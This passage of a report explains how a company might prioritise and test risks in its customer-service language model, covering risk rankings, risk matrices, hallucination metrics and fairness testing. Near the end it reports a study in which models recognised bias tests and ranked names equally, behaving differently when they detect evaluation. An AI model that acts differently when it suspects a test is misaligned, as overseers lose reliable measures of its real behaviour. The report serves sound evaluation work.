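Much of the pattern comes from the mix of applications. Fifteen summarised text and 13 answered from retrieved documents, tasks where the most obvious failure is a wrong answer. Twelve served the organisation's own staff, and 12 had a person checking the work, which probably made security and toxic content less pressing than on a public website. A supplier should therefore not conclude from the 3 in the table that attacks are a minor problem.

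The individual cases are more useful than the totals. For MIND Interview, which screens job candidates, the priority was unfair bias, because many countries have laws on fair recruitment. For Checkmate, which checks suspicious messages for the public, the worry was that attackers would get it to label a fraudulent message as authentic. The closest match to the supplier's assistant is a customer service chatbot that Fourtitude built for utilities and public bodies in Malaysia. As an example of the priorities for that chatbot, AI Verify Foundation gives content that might offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities. An electricity company elsewhere might put that danger near the bottom of its list.

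Fourtitude and Changi Airport, whose chatbot also serves the public, chose a bottom-up approach. Standard Chartered, a bank whose tool drafts emails to wealthy clients, chose down-selection, which suits a business with strict rules on investment advice. The pilot cannot show which approach finds more failures, because it has so few cases and no test results to compare.

### Why a ranking of risks to society does not carry over

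A company short of time might borrow a ranking from experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) published one in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, based on the judgments of 272 specialists in AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 risks. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

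These five risks had the highest average severity if governments and companies add no new safeguards:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe within five years | Can the supplier test for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | Hardly; they belong to the model it buys |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | Hardly |
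| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | No |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Yes |

The experts were judging the combined effect of all AI systems on the world. False information is the only listed risk that a tariff assistant plainly produces, and its fifth place reflects the damage from all AI falsehoods, of which wrong exit fees are a tiny part. The severity scale is also far too coarse for one product. It counts a financial loss between $10,000 and $1 million as "minor", along with a privacy breach that affects up to 1,000 people. If the assistant wrongly promised 1,000 customers their $75 back, the scale would class the $75,000 total as minor, but the supplier's managers would disagree.

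The order within the top five means little, since the averages differ by only 0.05. Saeri and colleagues also point out that the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another. They asked about sectors, but grouped utilities with shops and transport.

The study offers evidence that the risks experts worry about most are not always the ones rated most severe. In a separate question, all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance, which includes trusting an AI system too much in an emergency, ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some risks outside an expert's own field may come to mind more easily, or the experts may care about something that the severity scale leaves out. If the second is right, the concern was reasonable and the scale was flawed. The two rankings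 also come from different groups, because the experts rated severity only in their own fields.

### The argument for following concern

The case for letting stakeholders set the order has three premises:

1. The team cannot test everything thoroughly, so it needs an order.
2. Stakeholders know which failures would hurt.
3. The team can combine their rankings into one.

It follows that the team should test in the combined order.

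The first premise, that testing resources are scarce, is true of nearly every company. In the Singapore pilot, teams spent so much time deciding what to test that they had little left for running the tests. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris said that running tests was the easy part and knowing which ones to run was the hard part. But scarcity is a reason to test in some order, not specifically in order of concern. It also matters less for the first few test cases, which take few resources. If the team writes ten questions for every dimension before going deeper into any of them, a mistake in the ranking delays the thorough tests but leaves no dimension wholly untested.

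Service staff know which wrong answers lead to complaints, and a doctor knows which omission from a medical report is dangerous. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants in the pilot asked for business leaders, product owners, subject experts and compliance teams to take part in testing alongside developers.

Customers are missing from that list, although they bear much of the harm. IMDA warns that the people affected may not be users, as when a doctor consults a diagnostic tool about a patient. The experts in the Delphi study rated users and other affected people as highly or extremely vulnerable to almost all of the 24 risks, but gave them little responsibility for addressing those risks. A company that consults only the people responsible will therefore hear little from users and others affected.

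A team that votes on what to test can miss failures that none of its members would notice. One practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues said that his team had tested a training chatbot and found nothing wrong with its tone. Then a young Black woman tried it and said that it seemed really patronising.

News reports may also influence what stakeholders worry about. A legal department may rank false promises first after reading that an airline's chatbot wrongly promised a refund, then rank attacks first after reading about a data theft, even though the assistant has not changed. There is little direct evidence of how strongly this affects product teams, and the experts' worry about overreliance is at most a hint of it. A news report can still be a good reason to change the order if it reveals a danger that applies to the product. The team can ask each group which incident it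 has in mind and check whether the same thing could happen with its own assistant.

Disagreement between groups complicates the third premise. Ten of the 19 practitioners in van der Maden and colleagues' study struggled to agree with colleagues on what an evaluation was for. One described four levels of concern. His employer cared most about hallucinations, the vendor and the users each cared about something else, and the technical staff wanted to know whether their settings were right. At another company, a meeting to clear up the confusion revealed that designers and product managers were talking about the user's experience and the AI engineers about something quite different. They settled on groundedness, partly because product managers could understand it and partly because it was the option they objected to least.

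A compromise like this is enough to get testing started, but the least unpopular dimension need not be the most important one.

Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees the Risk?*, tried to measure such disagreement. The researchers, most of them at IBM, took three AI systems and had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, list nine kinds of stakeholder for each: three of users, three of people directly affected and three of people indirectly affected. For medical diagnosis, the list included surgeons, patients and family members. A language model then predicted which risks applied from each one's point of view. To reduce the effect of wording, the researchers rephrased each description in six ways, and kept a risk for a stakeholder only if the model named it in every version that produced any risks at all. One of the nine stakeholders for fraud detection produced no risks in any version, so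 the researchers left it out. They counted a conflict whenever any two stakeholders differed on a risk:

| System | Stakeholders | Risks | Conflicts | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 8 | 30 | 20 | 66% |
| Medical diagnosis | 9 | 47 | 10 | 21% |
| Autonomous vehicle | 9 | 25 | 14 | 56% |

No surgeon, patient or fraud analyst took part, so these rates describe how a model's output changes when the prompt mentions a different role. The definition of conflict also easily produces high rates. Suppose each of nine simulated stakeholders has an independent 10% chance of flagging a given risk. The chance that at least two differ is 1 − 0.9⁹ − 0.1⁹, or about 61%. A low rate is ambiguous too, because a risk that the strict rule removed for every stakeholder counts as agreement. The interviews are therefore better evidence that groups disagree, though they don't provide a rate.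 Yadav and colleagues' method might still help a team think of groups it had forgotten to ask.

### Combining the rankings

The supplier asks three departments to rank four dimensions. The first choice gets 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last 0, a method that voting theorists call the Borda count:

| Department | Hallucination | Prompt injection | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
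| Service staff | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Legal | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Security | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Hallucination ranks first, although only one department put it at the top, because the other two put it second. The method gives a high rank to failures that every department takes fairly seriously.

The table is less convincing about bias, which ties with toxicity. The lawyers ranked bias first and both other departments ranked it last. The lawyers may know something the others don't, for instance that unequal treatment of customers could break the law. The points don't reflect how strong a concern is, because every step in a ranking counts the same. The table would look the same whether the lawyers thought bias was far worse than hallucination or only slightly worse.

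The totals also depend on choices unrelated to danger. If the engineers vote separately and agree with the security department, toxicity moves ahead of bias by 4 points to 3. The tie also breaks when the team finishes testing hallucination and recounts the remaining three dimensions with 2, 1 and 0 points. Prompt injection then has 4, toxicity 3 and bias 2, although no department has changed its ranking.

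An alternative is to test first whatever any department calls grave, meaning that even one case would be unacceptable. Suppose the lawyers call bias grave and the security department says the same of prompt injection, which could expose customers' data. The service staff regard wrong answers as a constant nuisance, but one that they can usually put right by phone. Using the points only to order dimensions within each level, the team gets:

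| Rule | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points alone | Hallucination | Prompt injection | Bias and toxicity (tied) | – |
| Grave failures first | Prompt injection | Bias | Hallucination | Toxicity |

The team then consults a charity for people who depend on medical equipment at home. The service staff had been thinking about exit fees, but the charity calls a wrong answer about priority during power cuts grave. Hallucination therefore returns to first place in the testing order, followed by prompt injection, bias and toxicity.

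The second rule protects a minority with a serious worry, but departments can abuse it by calling their favourite subjects grave. If they all do this, the rule no longer ranks anything. The supplier can limit this by asking for a short written explanation of who would be hurt and how, or which legal duty the company would breach. The team can also use these notes if it later has to justify a bottom-up choice. If the law forbids a failure outright, the team should put that failure in the first group without a vote and may later set a hard gate for it.

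It would also help to ask about outcomes, because prompt injection is a cause that can lead to different ones. The lawyers may have ranked it third because they were thinking of a forbidden $50 credit, while the security staff were thinking of a leak of customer records. Asking about each outcome separately would show whether the two groups disagree.

### Scoring risks with a matrix

Many organisations prefer to estimate severity and likelihood directly and combine them in a risk matrix, a grid with one on each axis. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) still uses this method. Teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. A likelihood score of 2 means a 5% to 20% chance, 3 means 20% to 50%, and 4 means 50% to 80%. Teams may also give some risks more weight, so concern can still influence the result.

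In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox argued that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. It gives the same score to very different risks, and sometimes a higher score to the smaller risk.

Both faults are easy to reproduce. Chances of 6% and 19% both score 2, although one is three times the other. For the second fault, suppose the supplier gives impact 3 to losses between $10,000 and $100,000, and impact 4 to losses between $100,000 and $1 million:

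| Risk | Chance | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave of wrongly promised refunds | 45% | $90,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | $40,500 |
| Leak of customer data | 21% | $110,000 | 3 × 4 = 12 | $23,100 |

The leak scores higher but has little more than half the expected loss. A team might still test it first, for example because a leak cannot be undone, but then it should give that reason and not rely on the score.

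Cox claims that a risk matrix can be worse than choosing at random. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains his argument, notes that this can happen when likelihood falls as impact rises, which is a common pattern. For a two-by-two matrix, let *p* be the chance of a failure and *s* the loss as a share of the worst possible loss. Each counts as high above 0.5, and a risk rates "medium" if one of them is high and "low" if neither is. Suppose that *p* = 0.75 − *s* for every risk. A failure with *p* = 0.65 and *s* = 0.10 rates medium, with an expected loss of 0.065. One with *p* = 0.40 and *s* = 0.35 rates low, but its expected loss is 0.14. Every medium risk on this line has an expected loss below 0.125, and every low risk has one of at least 0.125. The matrix therefore gets every comparison between a medium and a low risk wrong, while a coin toss would get about half of them right.

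Real risks will not lie on such a neat line, so this is a warning about what can happen, not an estimate of how often it does. But the supplier's risks roughly follow the pattern, with frequent small billing errors and rare large leaks.

Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that matrices have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. He defends them as a quick way to get results from a workshop and a clear way to present data. In a second reply, he objects that the table of consequences in Cox's paper is a poor example, and that it groups probabilities without properly describing each level of likelihood. Better descriptions would make people's scores more consistent, but they would not prevent the error in the example above, which the bands alone caused even though the team knew the exact figures. His defence therefore supports using matrices for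 discussion and display more than for deciding the order of tests.

Clear descriptions are especially important for a chatbot, because likelihood can refer to one conversation or to a whole year. If the assistant discloses another customer's data in 0.1% of conversations, the chance per conversation is far below 5% and scores 1. Over 10,000 conversations, the chance of at least one disclosure is more than 99.99% (1 − 0.999^10,000) and scores 5. If likelihood is measured over a year, almost every failure scores 5, so impact decides the order.

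The supplier can avoid much of this by using a matrix only to separate obviously large risks from obviously small ones, and comparing the rest using actual estimates of frequency and loss. The UK toolkit recommends drawing on past data, expert judgment and experiments, since AI projects have little history. The team's own tests soon provide some data. If the model failed 6% of tariff questions, for example, the team could expect roughly 600 wrong answers for every 10,000 such questions, replace its guess with that figure and reconsider the order of testing.

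## Hallucination: wrong, unsupported and out-of-scope answers

Hallucination came first in the supplier's testing order, but people use the word for three different faults:

- An inaccurate answer is false. The assistant quotes an exit fee of $60 when the fee is $75.
- An ungrounded answer has no support in the documents that the search retrieved.
- An out-of-scope answer deals with a subject that the assistant should decline, such as which shares to buy.

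An answer can have one of these faults without the others. If last year's tariff sheet is still in the document store and gives the fee as $60, it can lead to an answer that is grounded but false, as the forum post with the wrong exit fee can. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) acknowledges that its detector misses such answers. An answer can also be true but unsupported. The assistant might correctly tell a customer that she can report her move on her account page, when no retrieved document mentions this and the model guessed it from how such websites usually work.

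In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), people rated a university policy assistant's answers from 0 to 2. The answers averaged 1.63 for groundedness but only 1.24 for correctness, so the assistant followed its documents better than it answered the questions. True but ungrounded statements seem rarer, at least when models are told to use only the data provided. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) measured their rate in models' analyses of databases at 4.08% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and zero for most models.

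Publications also define hallucination differently. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) counts only unsupported answers as hallucinations, and treats poor document retrieval and outdated training data as separate problems. IMDA counts both false and unsupported answers. The $60 answer would therefore be a hallucination under IMDA's definition but not under *HalluHard*'s.

### Supported or merely not contradicted

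The supplier defined a false tariff statement as one that contradicts the tariff documents in force. If the assistant promises a new customer a $20 welcome credit that no document mentions, the promise is not false by this definition because it does not contradict the documents. A groundedness test is stricter because it requires a passage supporting the claim.

The choice of rule can change the failure rate. If the documents support 90 of 100 claims, contradict three and don't mention seven, the failure rate is 3% under the looser rule and 10% under the stricter one. The stricter rule makes sense for prices, deadlines and entitlements, since customers may hold the company to them. It makes less sense for remarks like "Moving house can be stressful", so the team should apply it only to claims that someone could check.

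### Checking one answer claim by claim

A customer asks, "I'm moving out next month. What do I need to do, and will I pay the exit fee?" Before running the test, the team writes an expected answer from the current documents. It contains four facts: the fee is $75, the supplier waives it for customers who give notice before they move, customers can give notice on the account page, and they must send a final meter reading.

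The assistant replies: "The exit fee is $75, but you won't pay it if you tell us before you move. You can do this on your account page, at least 14 days ahead. Your final bill will arrive within 10 days."

The team then splits the reply into separate claims, by hand or with a language model, and checks each one twice:

| Claim | Does a retrieved passage support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The exit fee is $75 | Yes | Yes |
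| Customers who give notice before moving don't pay it | Yes | Yes |
| They can give notice on the account page | No | Yes |
| They must give 14 days' notice | Yes, last year's tariff sheet | No |
| The final bill arrives within 10 days | No | No |

From the table, the team can compute three scores:

- Groundedness is the share of claims that the retrieved passages support: 3/5, or 60%.
- Precision is the share of claims that are accurate: also 3/5, or 60%.
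- Completeness, or recall, is the number of accurate claims divided by the number in the expected answer: 3/4, or 75%. The meter reading is missing.

The first two scores are equal but refer to different claims, so the team should keep the table as well as the percentages.

IMDA suggests that a question-answering application may put precision before completeness, because users can ask again if an answer is incomplete. That works only if they notice the gap, and a customer who has never heard of a final meter reading will not ask about it.

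### Testing retrieval separately

To find out why claims failed, the team compares the documents the search retrieved with those it should have retrieved. Answering the question about moving required two documents, the current tariff sheet and a help page for people moving house. The search returned the current sheet, last year's sheet and a page on solar payments. It found one of the two required documents, so retrieval recall is 1/2. Only one of the three documents it returned was required, so retrieval precision is 1/3.

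The missing help page explains the omitted meter reading and the guess about the account page. The 14 days came from last year's sheet. The model invented only the 10-day bill. A better system prompt might prevent that error, but fixing the others requires changes to the document store and the search.

IMDA advises teams to look at retrieval recall first, since models tend to be good at ignoring irrelevant passages. An old tariff sheet is harder to ignore because it covers the right subject. If the team has no list of correct documents and instead asks a language model whether each passage is relevant, the model will probably accept the old sheet. A simple rule that compares document names with such a list would catch it.

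### The Singapore Airlines test

The search assistant on Singapore Airlines' public website answers travel questions using the airline's own documents. In *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, the testing company Resaro describes how it examined the assistant in a project with IMDA. The test focused on inaccurate and incomplete answers, because wrong information about travel requirements could cost the airline money and damage its reputation.

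The airline supplied the questions from its internal tests, along with the correct answers and the documents they came from. Resaro expanded these to 2,800 questions. About two-thirds were new questions generated with a language model, and the rest were the airline's questions with changes such as misspellings and synonyms.

In the first stage, a language model split both the assistant's answers and the correct answers into claims. A second check compared them in both directions to find precision (*P*) and recall (*R*), which Resaro combined into one score:

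*F*₁ = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

The F1 score for the supplier's answer about moving is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75/(0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. Resaro counted a claim as precise only if the expected answer supported it. A true claim that the expected answer doesn't support lowers the score, so expected answers have to be thorough.

The second stage measured groundedness, retrieval precision and retrieval recall to locate the cause of any errors. Resaro ran both stages on the original and the altered questions to see whether misspellings led to worse answers.

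Resaro published the method but not the scores, so readers can copy the design but can't tell how often the assistant was wrong. The project's heavy use of generated questions may be a weakness, because a question that a model writes from a document usually has a clear answer in that document, and customers' questions often don't. Resaro suggests running each question several times in future tests and giving important claims more weight.

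### When one missing fact ruins an answer

Weighting matters most when a single fact determines what someone does next. For example, a colonoscopy report records how many polyps (growths that can turn into cancer) a doctor found in the bowel, and that number helps determine how soon the patient should have another examination. Suppose a language model's summary reproduces 19 of the report's 20 facts and adds nothing. The summary has 100% precision and 95% completeness, but if the missing fact is that the patient had five polyps, the next examination could come years too late.

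The team can mark the critical facts in each expected answer and fail any answer that omits or misstates one, so that a high average doesn't hide such an omission. For the question about moving, the critical fact is that the customer must give notice before leaving.

IMDA describes a test by Resaro that focused on such facts, namely names, dates, amounts and critical instructions. Resaro tested a language model that Tookitaki, a Singaporean company, uses to summarise alerts about possible money laundering. Of the 400 samples, 100 contained deliberate faults such as missing values or inconsistent numbers. Resaro measured precision, which on its own would not have detected the missing polyp count, because precision does not fall when a summary leaves something out. A summary that copies the whole source scores perfectly on both precision and completeness, so IMDA suggests measuring length as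 well.

Counting errors by claim can rank models differently from counting them by answer, as with the two versions of the supplier's assistant. A chart of older models in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that o3 got 12.7% of its claims wrong, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o. But 22.0% of o3's answers contained at least one major error, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's.

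### Questions the assistant should not answer

To test scope, the team writes questions that the assistant should refuse to answer. If the assistant has a fixed sentence for refusing, the team can grade the result with a simple text comparison. The most useful questions are just outside the assistant's subject. For a flight-booking application, IMDA suggests asking it to book a hotel or cancel someone else's ticket. The supplier could ask which heat pump to buy or how to rewire a fuse box.

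When a question is in scope but the documents don't contain the answer, the assistant should say that it doesn't know. KnowOrNot, a free tool from GovTech, tests this by removing one piece of information at a time and checking whether the model still tries to answer.

Models differ widely in how often they invent answers. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) asked models about things that did not exist. GLM-4.5 never invented an answer when given about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of documents, although this part of the test had few such questions. Granite-4-Tiny invented answers 96.3% of the time when given 128,000 tokens. Most models invented answers more often as the amount of text grew, which is a reason to retrieve a few good passages instead of the whole document store.

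Asking only about invented things can make a test too easy. Fan and colleagues found that models given no documents were more likely to decline questions about made-up artworks and research papers than about real but obscure ones. They suggest that models tend to guess about the obscure ones because they have seen traces of them. The supplier should therefore ask about a real tariff that it discontinued years ago as well as one that never existed. The same test also needs ordinary questions, because an assistant that declined everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

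### How often current models hallucinate

Published hallucination rates for leading models in 2026 range from about 4% to 60%, largely because the tests differ in difficulty and in what they count.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) asks models factual questions without giving them documents. It defines the hallucination rate as:

incorrect answers/(incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

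The hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so it measures what a model does when it fails to give the right answer. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably declines most questions, is next at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, at 79%, but has a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, is 67, so it answers about 12% of questions incorrectly, out of the 21% it fails to get right.

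Giving a model documents to work from does not eliminate hallucination. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports October 2026 results from a leaderboard run by Vectara, a software company, on which models summarise texts they are given. Four new models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, did better than all four, at 5.6%. Gemini 4 Argon, which was very reliable at declining questions when answering from memory, had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. A supplier that chose its model by the memory test could therefore find that it does worse than expected at summarising, which is closer to the supplier's own use.

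Fan and colleagues set a much harder test, with 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each followed by two more. Outside programming, they checked individual claims against the sources the models cited. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2-thinking, the rates were 53.8% and 38.2%. Newer models have since replaced both, but the kinds of error are still useful to know about. On research questions, web search reduced Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7.0%. The source still did not support the content of 29.5% of claims, so a link to a real document is weak evidence that an answer is grounded.

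On the questions that required citations, models also made errors more often later in a conversation, partly because they repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later. The supplier should include follow-up questions in its tests, for example by asking about the exit fee and then about the final bill.

A developer's own figure may be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and warns that rates on this test are much higher than in ordinary use. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the hallucination rate on OpenAI's launch page changed from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% between 3 and 4 September. OpenAI said it had made fixes to give its best estimate, and that most evaluations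 vary by a few percentage points. Two Stanford researchers pointed out that the system card did not give the number of test items.

### How accurate automatic checkers are

Checking claims by hand is slow. To test their automatic judge, Fan and colleagues used roughly 120 claims, which took two graduate students about 10 hours to check. The judge agreed with the students on 87.9% of verdicts about whether a source supported the content, while the students agreed with each other on 92.5%.

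*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found even closer agreement. Three language models matched one person's verdicts on 90.1% to 95.0% of 101 claims. Gemini-3 Flash missed none of the 46 unsupported claims and GPT-5.2 missed one, while the models wrongly flagged three to five of the 55 supported claims. The checker in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found 86% of unsupported claims, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported.

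Even a good checker can produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Nearly half the claims in the 101-claim sample were unsupported, but a finished product should have a much lower rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims by the supplier's assistant are unsupported. A checker that catches all 50 but wrongly flags 4 in every 55 supported claims would also raise about 69 false alarms. Only 42% of its flags would be right, and a team that accepted them all would report an unsupported rate of 12% instead of 5%. A person could correct this by reviewing the 119 flagged claims, which is far less work than checking all 1,000. The person should also read a sample of the unflagged claims, in case the checker misses more than the team assumes.

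Matching the human raters' average score doesn't prove that a checker works, because the two can still disagree on individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, GPT-5.4 gave the university assistant an average groundedness score of 1.67, and the human raters gave it 1.63. But their agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.40 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For correctness, kappa was 0.14, and GPT-5.4 gave higher scores than the human raters, averaging 1.44 against their 1.24.

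## Bias and toxicity: comparing groups of answers and judging single ones

A grader can usually recognise toxicity, meaning abusive, hateful or threatening text, by reading a single answer. If the supplier's assistant calls a customer an idiot, the answer fails no matter how the assistant treats anyone else. Bias in decisions is rarely visible in a single answer. When the assistant refuses Fatima a $40 credit, its answer may be polite and give a plausible reason. The grader would have to compare it with the answer to the same request from Emily to see that she would have received the credit.

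A stereotype can be visible in a single answer, as in "Women tend to find tariffs confusing". IMDA classes such statements as undesirable content, separately from bias in decision making. Other stereotypes appear only when many answers are compared. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five language models, mostly older ones, write recommendations for job candidates with identical qualifications. The models used more adjectives of warmth and fewer of assertiveness for the female versions. They were largely repeating words that the researchers had put in the résumés, but nobody could have spotted the pattern from one recommendation that called a woman "understanding".

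### Parity testing

In parity testing, the team compares the application's results for different groups. It first decides which facts may affect a decision. For the supplier's credits, the length of a power cut may count, but a customer's race or fluency in English may not. The team then runs a representative set of requests from each group. Suppose the assistant approves 60 of 100 requests in fluent English and 45 of 100 in imperfect English. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one:

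45%/60% = 0.75

Under the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use in hiring, a ratio below 0.8, like the supplier's, is a sign of possible bias that someone should investigate. The team can use the rule as a rough warning, though it was not written for electricity credits.

The ratio ignores the number of cases. Approving 9 of 20 requests from one group and 12 of 20 from the other also gives 0.75, but chance could easily produce that gap. With the same approval rates and 100 requests in each group, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The ratio also depends on whether the team counts approvals or refusals. If the assistant approves 98% of one group's requests and 90% of the other's, the ratio is 0.92 and the assistant passes, although it refuses the second group five times as often.

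Pooling different kinds of decision can hide a gap between groups. Suppose the assistant approves 80 of 100 requests about late bills from each of two groups, but approves 60 of 100 requests about moving house from one group and 40 of 100 from the other. The ratio of approval rates for moving house is 0.67. When all requests are pooled, the rates are 70% and 60%, and the ratio rises to 0.86, which looks acceptable.

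Something similar happened at Pymetrics, whose software screens job applicants through online games and does not rely on a language model. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that the company had pooled all its applicants and found no gap that called for legal scrutiny. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) then examined 1,746 positions separately and found that 10.62% had an adverse impact on Black applicants. The supplier should likewise calculate a ratio for each kind of request, provided each has enough cases that a low ratio is unlikely to be due to chance.

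### Why fairness measures conflict

The impact ratio ignores whether the decisions were correct. Suppose that group A lives where power cuts are longer, so 60 of its 100 requests meet the supplier's rules for a credit, compared with 40 of 100 for group B. The assistant makes mistakes at the same rate for both:

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying requests approved (true positive rate) | 54 of 60, or 90% | 36 of 40, or 90% |
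| Other requests approved (false positive rate) | 4 of 40, or 10% | 6 of 60, or 10% |
| All requests approved | 58 of 100, or 58% | 42 of 100, or 42% |
| Approvals that were correct (positive predictive value) | 54 of 58, or 93% | 36 of 42, or 86% |

The first two rows show equal treatment, but the impact ratio is 42/58, or 0.72, so the assistant fails the four-fifths rule. Its approvals are also less reliable for group B. If the assistant made no errors, the ratio would fall to 0.67, because it would approve 60 requests from group A and 40 from group B. To equalise the approval rates, the supplier would have to refuse some customers who qualify or pay some who don't.

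IMDA cites the impossibility theorem, a mathematical result showing that no system can satisfy every desirable measure of fairness at once, so the team has to choose which to use. For a hiring tool meant to avoid missing good candidates, IMDA suggests comparing true positive rates if a person reviews the recommendations, and positive predictive values if nobody does. Nobody reviews the supplier's credits, which favors positive predictive values. There is still a good case for true positive rates, because a wrong approval costs the company at most $50, while a wrong refusal denies a customer money they were entitled to.

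The rules themselves can be unfair even when error rates are equal. If the supplier gave credits only to people who complained in written English, the assistant could apply that rule perfectly and still put one group at a disadvantage.

### Perturbation testing

In perturbation testing, the team changes one detail that should not matter, reruns the request and compares the two answers. The team does not need to know the correct decision, only that it should be the same both times.

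Suppose the supplier writes 200 pairs of requests that differ only in the customer's name. The answers are equally good in 180 pairs, worse for the name from group A in 14, and worse for the name from group B in six. The sign test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. It leaves out the 180 tied pairs, which favour neither group, and treats each of the other 20 as a coin toss. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 tosses, 120,920 (about 12%) split 14 to 6 or more unevenly, so chance could easily explain the difference.

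This result does not show that the assistant is unbiased. Group A did worse by eight pairs in 200, or 4 percentage points. With the same proportions in 400 pairs, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. Large studies can detect much smaller gaps. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications each, which differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively White. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap was 2.12 points, about half the supplier's, but far too large to be chance in that many pairs.

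None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, even after Gao and colleagues allowed for the number of models they tested. A team should therefore look for gaps in both directions.

IMDA also suggests reporting the share of outcomes that change, which in the supplier's test is 20 of 200, or 10%. Some of those changes may be variation between runs. The team can check by running each request twice with the same name. If 9% of outcomes still change, most of the 10% is variation between runs.

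### Mistakes in designing the pairs

A pair of prompts is informative only if they differ in nothing but the group they refer to. Keita and colleagues found that models estimated salaries about 1% to 3% higher for male versions of a résumé, but the male versions also contained words such as "technical" where the female ones had "understanding". When the descriptions were identical, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models when the models acted as an ordinary recruiter, and in only one of four when they acted as a senior expert.

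The same study shows that the result depends on which output the team compares. The salary gap was consistent, while the lists of recommended jobs tilted only slightly towards management for men. The supplier should compare the credit, the information and the tone separately, because an assistant could give two customers the same $40 credit but explain the appeals process to only one of them.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models always ranked four applications equal when they differed only in the applicant's name or only in a hobby. When asked what such a request was for, the models called it a bias test 89% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the applications also varied in quality.

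Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons between groups and found no statistically significant difference in any of them after correcting for the number of comparisons. Their method could have missed small gaps. When they tested it by planting artificial gaps in the triage rankings, it recovered a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably detect one of 0.10. List order had at least as much effect as any name, with the first candidate gaining an average of 0.11 places. The supplier can avoid both problems by sending each version as a separate message, mixed in with unrelated questions, as real customers would.

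### Two company tests

MIND Interview's tool scores job candidates' answers to interview questions. *Fairly AI x Mind* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) describes how the testing firm Fairly AI kept the answers fixed and varied the candidates' sex and race, first separately and then together. Fairly AI ran the scoring several times and required an impact ratio of at least 0.8.

Testing combinations of sex and race is worthwhile because separate tests can miss bias. A tool that passes 60% of White men and Black women but 40% of White women and Black men passes 50% of each sex and each race, so separate tests would find no difference. The 0.8 threshold is too lenient for this design because the answers were identical, whereas in ordinary hiring one group may have better answers than another. A consistent ratio of 0.85 would pass, even though only sex or race could explain it.

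SEEK, the company behind the job site JobStreet, tested a feature that tells candidates how well they match a vacancy. The testing firm AIDX Tech invented 10 to 15 candidates in each of three industries and expanded them into about 5,000 profiles. Some profiles changed the candidate's race, gender or language. Others only reworded the original, which shows how much the feature's answers vary with wording alone. A language model then compared the answers.

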